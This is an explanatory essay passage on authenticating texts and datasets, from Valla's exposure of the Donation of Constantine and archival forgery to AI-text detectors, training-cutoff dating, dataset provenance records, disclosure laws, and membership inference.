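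Valla showed that the Donation was false, and later scholars worked out when it was written. Christopher Coleman summarizes their evidence in the introduction to his 1922 translation of the *Discourse*. The full text uses *synclitus* for the senate and *banda* for a military standard, where classical Latin has *senatus* and *vexillum*. Many of its expressions are typical of the papal office under Stephen II and Paul I, who reigned from 752 to 767, and one passage closely resembles a letter that Paul sent in 757. The forger therefore probably worked in the 750s or 760s, more than 400 years after Constantine.

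### What an anachronism proves

A text can't be older than its latest datable element. If t₁ to tₙ are the earliest possible dates of the words and facts in it, then

date of the text ≥ max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

One true anachronism is therefore enough to refute a claimed date, even if everything else fits. Suppose someone sends an editor a PDF of the barley article, dated 2019, to prove that it exists. If the article attributes its small sample to the Covid lockdowns of 2020, the date is false. The date could still be false if the article mentions nothing later than 2019, since someone could have written it that way recently.

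A text without anachronisms is slightly more likely to be genuine, because some forgers make mistakes. If experts could find an anachronism in half of all forgeries and in no genuine texts, finding none would double the odds that a text was genuine. But nobody knows how skilful a particular forger was, and a skilful forger leaves no anachronisms.

The earliest possible dates rest partly on an argument from silence. Historians know that Constantine's officials weren't called satraps, because many Roman laws and letters survive and the title doesn't appear in them. But a slang word or technical term may have been used for decades before its first surviving appearance, so an apparent anachronism may only reflect a gap in the record.

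### The objection that someone added it later

An anachronism in a suspect text may be a copyist's addition to a genuine original, so scholars look for copies without the suspect words. If one branch of the copies' family tree lacks them, a later addition is the natural explanation. If every copy has them, scholars ask whether the text still makes sense without them and how widely they are spread through it.

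Coleman lists late or unusual expressions in at least 13 of the Donation's numbered sections, and the word "satraps" appears in three of them. A copyist who added all these expressions would have rewritten most of the decree.

The first writers known to mention the Donation lived in the ninth century. Popes had argued with emperors and other bishops for hundreds of years before then, and this decree would have been their best evidence. A defender could still say that an eighth-century scribe put an old decree into the Latin of his own day, but that wouldn't explain why no earlier writer is known to have mentioned it.

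### Forgers and critics

The historian Anthony Grafton calls forgery the "criminal sibling" of criticism. In *Forgers and Critics*, he describes forgers who needed real learning to produce convincing fakes, and scholars who sharpened their methods by exposing them. Readers of Valla's *Discourse* learned how to catch a forger, but also which mistakes to avoid in a forgery.

According to Neil Godfrey's 2009 notes on the book, *Forgery in the ancient world*, Grafton thinks readers should be alert to forgery when a writer claims to have copied ancient texts word for word. Godfrey adds that readers had no way to check such a claim.

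Tests based on anachronism and style, like checks for complete metadata, become less useful once forgers know about them. Valla's arguments still show that the Donation of Constantine is a forgery because its author can't revise it. People who pass off machine-written text as their own can read about the latest tests and revise the text before submitting it.

### Words that became common after 2022

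Machine-written text rarely contains a true anachronism, because language models learned their words from people. But models use some words much more often than people do. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word. It extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "underscores" in 14 times as many.

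Vocabulary also changes when research topics change. In 2021, during the Covid pandemic, 190 words were unusually frequent, and nearly all concerned the subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words were unusually frequent, and nearly all were style words, most of them verbs. A new research topic wouldn't make authors in every field use "showcasing" more often.

Each word's excess use gives a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts that models processed. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, so if people's own habits hadn't changed, models had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised the minimum by counting abstracts that contained any word from a set. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave a minimum of 13.4%, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%.

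Many machine-edited abstracts contain none of these words, so the true share was higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate it. Let β be the share of documents that a model helped to write, q the share that contain a marker word, h the share that would contain one if people had written everything, and m the share of machine-assisted documents that contain one. Then

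q = (1 − β) · h + β · m

and, since m can't exceed 1,

β = (q − h) / (m − h) ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%, which means that at least 25% of abstracts were machine-assisted. With a large enough set of words, nearly every machine-assisted document contains at least one, so this minimum is close to the true share. By this method, models had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025. A full paper counts even if its author only used a model to polish a single section.

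The result is more sensitive to the prediction when the set of words is large. Suppose people alone would use a word from the set in 80% of abstracts, and 93.6% of abstracts now contain one. The formula then gives 68%. If people had picked up some of these words from machine-written text and now used one in 85% of abstracts, the result would be 57%. Holzwarth and colleagues extended a trend from 2018–2022 by three years, and they accept that habits may have changed in either direction. Some authors now avoid words thought to be signs of AI, as Grafton would expect. A survey by the publisher Wiley offers some independent support, since over 70% of responding researchers in mid-2025 used models for help with writing.

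### Machine text submitted as human

Developers and researchers who pay for samples of human writing may also receive a model's work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a model, based partly on keystroke records that showed when workers pasted text. Both the models and the marketplace have changed since then, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

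*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Since 2023, applicants have had to sign a statement that they didn't use generative AI, but in 2025 the commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay from 56% of applicants as written mainly by AI.

Essays from before ChatGPT provide a check on that figure, because any flag on them is almost certainly false. GPTZero flagged fewer than 1% of those earlier applicants, so false positives at the same rate would explain less than one of the 56 percentage points. The true share could be higher, since Isley and colleagues could not count the machine-written essays that GPTZero missed.

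Human readers did much worse. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them machine-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, they would rate the machine-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, so an honest applicant whose style resembled a model's could receive a lower mark.

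### The error rates of detectors

Some developers put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their models' output. Without one, a detector can rely only on style. Older detectors mostly measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to produce likely words. Many newer ones are classifiers, programs that learn from large numbers of examples of human and machine writing.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on six kinds of writing, including restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on passages of about 500 words.

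| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a simple request, missed (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI text imitating a particular author, missed (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Human restaurant reviews wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.8% | 1% | 2.2% |
| AI restaurant reviews missed, depending on the model (Jabarian and Imas) | 0–2% | 2–7% | 0–4.5% |

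The figures for restaurant reviews are probably better than a buyer of reviews would get in practice. A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold, the score at which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the same texts they used to test the detector, separately for each kind of writing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's threshold was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A buyer wouldn't know the best threshold in advance.

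Epoch AI used each detector's default setting, which makes its test a better guide to ordinary use. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 495 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by either detector on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts.

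Imitation is a bigger problem. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked them for a new piece in the same style. Three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing.

### Short, edited and non-native writing

Short texts give a detector less evidence, and many restaurant reviews have fewer than 50 words. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well on passages that short, but they considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for them.

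When a model edits a person's writing, a detector may flag the text as AI-generated. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the unedited 2013–2015 abstracts.

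Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a danger to honest authors, since the research and ideas were still the authors' own. But they asked the model for a general rewrite, not just corrected grammar, so the flags correctly indicated that the model had chosen many of the words. A detector can't measure how much of the thinking was the author's, and a university that punishes people for a high score is treating the score as if it did.

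Pangram also flagged 27% of the unedited theology abstracts from 2023–2025, but only 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors treat fields unevenly. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, so it seems at least as likely that theologians had started using AI.

Software that disguises machine-written text can defeat detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts through one such program, each detector flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram resisted a different program, so the result depends on the program and the detector. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of human authorship than a high score is of machine authorship.

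Early detectors were often unfair to people writing in a second language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found this bias in several popular detectors. Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that the difference was significant only in texts under 300 words. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false positives among international applicants, whose essays were 250 to 500 words. This suggests the problem is smaller in good current detectors, at least for essays of that length.

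Some free detectors still flag human writing as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers before ChatGPT was released. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study did not include native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error came from writing in a second language. One author also works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The results still show that interpreting a score requires knowing which detector produced it.

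### One document or many

The essayist Freddie deBoer describes a typical dispute in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. A reader accused him of using AI in an old post, and Pangram labeled the passage 100% AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer got the same result himself, but insists that he never uses AI to write or edit. An outsider can't tell from style alone whether Pangram or deBoer is wrong about the passage. Drafts and a revision history would be better evidence.

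Style is more reliable for estimating the share of machine-written text in a large collection, partly because weak evidence adds up. If people use "these" in a third of their abstracts, finding the word in one abstract can at most triple the odds that a model helped. But in a random sample of 10,000 abstracts, chance would typically move the share containing "these" by only half a percentage point, so it could not plausibly explain a rise from 33% to 50%.

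Rare words are stronger evidence about single documents. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as predicted in 2024 abstracts, so if people's own use of the word hadn't changed, at least 96% of the abstracts containing it had passed through a model. But most machine-edited abstracts don't contain it, and some people have always used it. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't identify individual machine-edited abstracts.

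An investigator can also correct a total for known errors. Suppose a detector flags 3,000 of the 10,000 restaurant reviews, and tests show that it catches 95% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The estimated machine-written share is

(0.30 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) ≈ 31%

If the detector really flags 5% of these diners' reviews, the share is 28%, which hardly changes the buyer's conclusion that the label is false. But the diners would face five times as many false accusations. Running the detector again doesn't help someone whose natural style resembles a model's, because it will probably make the same mistake. If the base rate were lower than in this example, each accusation would be even less reliable.

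### Dating a model's training data

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested such dates by measuring how well models predicted successive versions of the same document. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

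perplexity = e^loss

They averaged the perplexity scores for each month, excluding the most extreme, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

Three open models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's own copy. RedPajama, another open model, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, although its training data included a copy dated March 2023.

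Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason. RedPajama had also learned from large collections of web pages, which contained many old copies of Wikipedia articles that the duplicate filters had missed. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from before 2023. Another model, FalconRW, had learned from data that excluded Wikipedia's own site, but it still best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other sites had copied them.

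The effective cutoff is therefore the date of the versions a model learned best, which can be years before its data ends. Scholars placed the Donation in Paul I's time in a similar way, by finding the dated documents whose language it matched most closely. Valla's method instead limits how old a text can be, and a single late element is enough to set that limit. Applied to RedPajama, his method would mean looking for the latest fact the model knows, even if older facts are far more common in its data.

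The same method could expose a false cutoff. If a company claims that a model's data ends in 2021, but the model can describe an unexpected event from 2022 without searching the web, some of its data is from after 2021. If the model can't describe the event, its data may still run past 2021, since models fail to learn many facts in their training data.

The company could also argue, like someone who blames a document's anachronisms on a later copyist, that the original data ended in 2021 but a later round of training added some newer text. An investigator can test this much as scholars tested the Donation of Constantine, by checking how widely the late material is spread. A few facts from 2022 on one subject would fit a small addition. But if the model predicts the 2022 versions of thousands of unrelated Wikipedia articles better than the 2021 versions, the company must have added a great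 deal of newer text, and its stated cutoff is misleading even if the original data did end in 2021.

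## Dataset records, signatures and custody

Testing a model can show that its stated cutoff is wrong, but the developer's records could show exactly which data the model was trained on and when. Those records need testing too, because a developer can write a false record as easily as a false label. Historians test official documents through diplomatics, the study of whether a document is what it appears to be.

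### Diplomatics

*Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) explains that in the ancient world a document counted as authentic if a temple, public office or archive had kept it. People abused this by depositing forgeries, so in the sixth century the emperor Justinian's law code set out practical rules for recognizing them. The rules covered only documents of that time, not the old charters that people used to support political and religious claims.

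A dispute between scholars led to better rules for detecting forged documents. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a member of a Jesuit society that studied the lives of saints, declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. This cast doubt on many similar charters at the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had worked there, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about 200 documents into groups and compared their ink, script, abbreviations, standard phrases, signatures and seals. A scholar who knows how a royal office normally produced its charters can spot one that departs from that practice.

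Duranti distinguishes three independent kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has guaranteed it, diplomatically authentic if the right person produced it following the practices of its stated time and place, and historically authentic if its contents are true.

Medieval landowners who had lost their charters to fire or war sometimes made new ones with the same text and counterfeit seals, though the rights described were real. An official may also issue a certificate in the correct form, with a genuine signature and seal, that contains false information, and this case matters more for datasets.

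In *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, Duranti (1999) distinguishes between creating a reliable electronic record, whose content people can trust, and preserving its authenticity over time. Careful storage helps preserve authenticity, but it can't correct false content.

### John Drewe's false archives

The English con man John Drewe exploited people's trust in archives much as the ancient forgers had. The Art Newspaper reports that in 1986 he answered an advertisement by John Myatt, a painter who offered "genuine fakes". Drewe went on to sell Myatt's work as paintings by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others, relying on the paperwork to pass them off. Myatt used household paint, and Houghton (2003) writes in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that the paintings "were not even good forgeries".

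To invent a sale, he would ask an archive for a photocopy of a real dealer's letterhead, type the details on an old typewriter, paste the pieces together and photocopy the result. He could include the archive's stamp, so that the page looked like a copy of a document in its collection. One Nicholson expert doubted a painting, but when he saw the papers he decided he must be mistaken.

Drewe also slipped a photograph of a fake Giacometti into a gallery's album in the Tate Archive, and replaced exhibition catalogues in two London libraries with forged ones that listed Myatt's paintings. Houghton, who ran the Tate's library and archive, points out that staff look for people taking things out, not putting things in. Drewe had given the archive £20,000 for cataloguing, which made him look like a benefactor.

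The scheme began to fail when people checked the archives. According to The Independent, a dealer who had paid £18,000 for a Nicholson watercolour checked its history at the Tate and discovered it was a forgery. The Tate's archivist also had to confirm that certain documents were copies of originals in her collection, but couldn't find them. She first suspected that the originals had been misfiled or stolen, and only later that they had never existed.

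Stronger evidence came from the National Art Library, which owned two copies of one catalogue. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) explains that Drewe had replaced one copy without knowing about the other. His version listed three Giacomettis and included a picture of one, while the genuine catalogue listed only one and had no pictures. Drewe received a six-year prison sentence in 1999.

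An archive can protect a document only after it arrives, and only if staff control what people add as well as what they remove. The duplicate catalogue was strong evidence because Drewe had no chance to alter it. Similarly, a dataset's buyer needs at least one record that the seller doesn't control.

### Five kinds of dataset record

| Record | Who makes the claim | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
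| Documentation | The dataset's creator or seller | Whether the answers are complete, consistent and in agreement with outside records |
| Lineage graph | Whoever ran the processing steps, or their software | Whether the steps fit together, and whether repeating them gives the same data |
| File hash | Whoever published the hash | Whether the file has changed since then |
| Signed manifest | The signer | Whether the signer's key signed it, and whether the file or manifest has changed since |
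| Proof of training data | The model's developer | Whether training on the declared data produces the declared model |

Documentation is the simplest kind. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have a datasheet, in which its creators answer standard questions about who collected the data, how and why. A datasheet is useful if its author is honest, but the earlier point about polished metadata applies to it. Many developers don't supply even basic documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 documentation pages on the hosting site Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a model.

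A lineage graph records each version of the data, the process that produced it and the versions it came from. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, describe the path that an investigator needs:

source → training item → dataset version → training run → model behaviour

A dataset record needs an explicit "generated from" link between each training item and its source. Suppose a source produces a training item in one case. In another case, a different source produces exactly the same item, and someone later attaches the first source's name to it. Without the link, the stored files are identical in both cases, and no later analysis can tell them apart. Someone can still record a false link. Software that logs each step as it happens reduces honest mistakes, but whoever controls the software can alter the log.

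A file hash is a number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 formula produces a 256-bit number, and changing one comma in a file of 10,000 reviews produces a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital library that publishes a hash of each file on arrival can therefore detect a later substitution like Drewe's, but not a forgery that was in the file when it arrived.

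Hashes can also cover single items. A company can hash each of its 10,000 reviews, hash those results in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left, which it publishes. It can later prove to a diner that her review was in the collection by showing her about 14 other hashes, because 10,000 items take 14 rounds of pairing. It doesn't have to show her anyone else's review. But the company could leave her review out of the published collection and train on it anyway.

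### Signed manifests and C2PA

A manifest is a list of statements about a file, together with the file's hash. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate from a trusted issuer links the public key to a name.

The best-known standard for such manifests comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. C2PA designed it mainly for photographs and video, but a manifest can also cover a collection of files. A manifest may state which program created a file, what edits someone made and which earlier files went into it. A checking program recomputes the hashes, tests the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. C2PA deliberately leaves readers to judge whether the statements are true. A missing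 manifest proves little, since most files never had one and people can remove them.

Suppose the company with the machine-written restaurant reviews signs a manifest for them, and a buyer checks it.

| Entry in the manifest | What the buyer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the review file | Whether the delivered file has the same hash | It does |
| Name of the signer | Whether the signature and certificate belong to the company | They do |
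| Date, with a stamp from an independent timestamp service | Whether the service's signature is valid | It is |
| Origin: "human-written" | Nothing in the manifest can test this | Unknown |

The program's checks are all correct and it reports a valid manifest, but a model wrote all the reviews. The manifest is like Duranti's official certificate with false contents, and a hurried buyer could easily take "valid" to mean "true".

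The signature does make the company easier to hold responsible. The company can't plausibly deny making the claim or quietly change it later, so the buyer has better evidence for a lawsuit. If someone exposes the lie, other buyers can find everything else the company signed. But the signer may be an honest reseller repeating what a supplier said, so a buyer should ask how the signer knows that people wrote the reviews.

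Signing earlier in the chain gives better evidence. If the website that first published the reviews had signed each one on arrival, the buyer would know which account sent it and when. A diner could still have pasted in a chatbot's answer, unless the review predates modern chatbots. An independent timestamp shows the latest date at which someone could have written a text, so a review with a trustworthy timestamp from 2015 can't have come from a modern chatbot. An anachronism in the text shows the earliest possible date.

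### Proofs of training data

None of these records shows that a developer trained its model on the file it describes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In their scheme, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. It commits to the checkpoints, the data and the settings by giving a verifier their hashes. The verifier then picks some stretches of training and repeats them. If training from one checkpoint on the declared data produces very nearly the next checkpoint, the result supports the developer's account of that stretch. The match is seldom exact because chips round numbers slightly differently.

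Repeating all the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to sample. If a share k of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats s of them at random,

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − k)ˢ

With 20 repeats, the verifier has a 64% chance of catching a developer who lied about 5% of the stretches, but only an 18% chance if the developer lied about 1%. Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less computation. A model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data declared for the preceding stretch, the developer probably didn't use that data.

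The verifier needs access to confidential data and checkpoints, which few developers would give to an outsider. Even a perfect proof shows only which file a model was trained on. If that file contains the machine-written reviews, the proof is correct even though the label "human-written" is false.

### Audits of dataset records

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes Shayne Longpre, carried out the first large audit of dataset records in 2023. It traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared their licence terms with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. The initiative later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content across all the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial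 use. Restrictions had evidently disappeared as data passed from one collection to the next.

These audits are now mainly of historical interest, because developers generate much more of their training data themselves. That should make records easier to keep, since one company controls every step. Chang and Zhu tested this in October 2026 on a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech that imitates care workers handing over to the next shift. Models had turned hand-written scenarios into notes, then spoken dialogue, and finally audio.

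Chang and Zhu reviewed 113 recordings, about an hour and a half of speech in total. Every recording had a matching transcript, note and list of facts that the note should contain. Two training runs used the same 182 clips, and the stored outputs corresponded exactly to the 39 clips set aside for testing.

The earlier part was documented much less well. The records identified the generating models only by alias, and an alias can point to a different version from one month to the next. They didn't show which speech program or code version had produced each clip, and one prompt used for checking had no version number. The team could therefore show which clips a model had learned from, but not exactly what had produced those clips.

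Chang and Zhu's remedy is to store a minimum set of facts with each item, including its hash, source scenario, the exact versions of the model, prompt and code, and the dataset versions and training runs that used it. Their audit is small. They work for Blossom AI and discuss selling access to such data, so they had some reason to present the collection favourably, which makes the gaps they reported more believable. Other companies may keep better records, but a firm that doesn't save model versions when it generates data usually can't recover them later.

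### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but their requirements for synthetic data differ. The table draws on the text of AB 2013 in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* and on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

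| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use synthetic data? | Required | Required |
| Which models generated it? | Not required | Names of models on the market, and information about any others |
| What was it for? | Optional | Not asked |
| Did the developer clean or modify its data? | Required, with the purpose | Use of AI to clean or enrich data falls outside the synthetic-data section |

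The EU's questions are more useful for tracing lineage. A developer that distills another company's model has to name that model and link to its summary if there is one, so a reader can trace the lineage back another step. California's Civil Code also defines synthetic data generation more narrowly, as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A developer that got 10,000 reviews from a one-line prompt might argue that it had no seed data.

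Neither law would necessarily expose the false label on the restaurant reviews. A developer that bought the reviews from the company could report them in good faith as human writing, and neither law requires developers to check suppliers' claims. Data brokers make tracing even harder. ECJ, a California law firm, notes that a developer might try to satisfy AB 2013 with a simple list of sources, which would reveal very little if a broker had supplied several datasets.

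Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before AB 2013's first deadline of January 1, 2026. xAI claims that the law exposes trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March. In reasoning quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he said the disclosures help the public decide whether to use a model, which makes them commercial speech that the state can regulate more freely. He also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

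*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force. The disclosures so far are broad. OpenAI's, for example, lists public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

The EU's requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027.

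### Who checks the disclosures

California has no routine process for checking the training data disclosures that AB 2013 requires. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

The EU's regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has more power. Under the Commission's notice, it gained authority to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. It can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, demand changes, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a developer used particular content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that the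 Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel, so an outsider with evidence of a false summary can report it to the Commission.

Blankvoort and colleagues independently assessed EU summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as an EU summary. They scored all five against up to 242 criteria, such as whether an answer was clear and complete.

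Three of the five models scored 100% for transparency on synthetic and other data. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, partly because its summary left out the field for models on the market and listed their names in the next field. Phi-4 scored 9%, although Microsoft's technical report describes synthetic data as the bulk of that model's training data.

These scores measure how well developers filled in the form. The assessors worked from the published documents and counted only the questions that applied to each model. A developer that falsely answered "no" to the question about synthetic data could therefore skip the follow-up questions and still score 100%, unless the assessors had other evidence.

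## Traces that training data leave in a model

A developer can leave a dataset out of its published summary of training data, but training on that dataset still changes the model. Membership inference looks for this change in the model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in the training data.

Suppose the owners of a restaurant review website suspect that a company trained a model on their reviews without permission. They can test this by measuring the model's loss on the reviews, since a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. A low loss on a single review proves little, because "The food was great and the staff were friendly" is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. The owners therefore need a second set of reviews that can't have been in the training data, and they have to show that the loss on their own reviews is unusually low by comparison.

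Researchers usually summarize the comparison as an AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

### Weak signals from ordinary training

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five scores on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. The table shows the results on Wikipedia articles for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

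| Score | What it measures | AUC, unseen articles from the same collection | AUC, unseen articles from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How poorly the model predicts the text | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | Loss minus another model's loss on the same text | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | Loss on the least expected words only | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | Loss divided by the text's size after compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
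| Neighbourhood | Loss compared with that of slightly altered versions | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The first column of results is the fair test, because both sets of articles came from the Pile, the source of the models' training data. All five scores did only slightly better than guessing. Results were similar on most other kinds of text, and computer code was the only kind on which any score reached an AUC above 0.6.

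Duan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the models were trained on an enormous collection only about once, so each text left little trace. The scores worked better on other models that had been trained on the same text several times. Second, texts outside the training data overlap with texts in it. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in biomedical papers outside the training data appeared somewhere in it.

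A weak signal can become clear over many texts. If the losses follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.516 on 10,000 training texts and 10,000 other texts would mean the average losses are about four standard errors apart. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, proposes testing whole datasets for this reason. But a large sample also makes it easier to detect differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with training.

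### Differences in date and topic

For the last column of the table, Duan and colleagues kept the same models and training articles but took the unseen articles from August 2023 or later. All five scores then seemed to work much better. This is misleading because the later articles describe new events in new words, so they share fewer phrases with the training data, and the model predicts them less well for that reason alone.

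Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, classified texts without querying any model. One popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published membership test identified 43.2% of the training texts. A program that used only the dates in the articles identified 52.3%, and one that used the words they contained identified 94.7%.

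Das and colleagues wrote programs that date a text from its contents. These beat the published results of membership tests on all eight test sets they examined, though sometimes narrowly. A membership test that does no better may also just be dating the text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a newer benchmark designed to control for differences in date.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, that the website can't know a test's false-positive rate without knowing how the model would have scored its reviews if it hadn't trained on them. The only sure way to find out is to retrain the model without the reviews, which no outsider can do with a large commercial model.

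An author might instead compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a book doesn't show that its developer trained it on the book.

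This objection is strongest for famous works. Hardly anyone quotes an ordinary restaurant review, so the website could publish a random selection of its reviews and keep the rest private for comparison. The two sets would then differ only by chance. But few owners think of this before they publish, and holding back half the reviews would be expensive.

### Strings planted at random

An easier way to use chance is to add something to the text. Mapmakers have long included fictitious streets or towns, and dictionaries have included invented names. If a rival's map shows the same fictitious street, the rival almost certainly copied it. The street is evidence in the same way as a copied error, except that the owner planted it on purpose. A model doesn't display its training data the way a map does its streets, so the owner has to test whether the planted text is unusually easy for the model to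 predict.

Suppose the website makes a list of 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, and hides it in the code of its pages, where programs that collect web pages will pick it up but readers won't see it. It later measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the planted string, that string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so it will come first by chance only once in 1,000 tries. More generally, if the owner chose one of N equally likely strings, the chance that it ranks among the first k without any training on it is at most

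k / N

The website's owner doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the planted string must not influence what other people write, so a meaningless string is best.

The website also has to prove that it didn't pick the string after seeing the results. It could do so by publishing a hash of the list and the chosen string before it releases the pages. It should also report how many models it tested. If it tests 50 models that never saw the string, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will rank it first.

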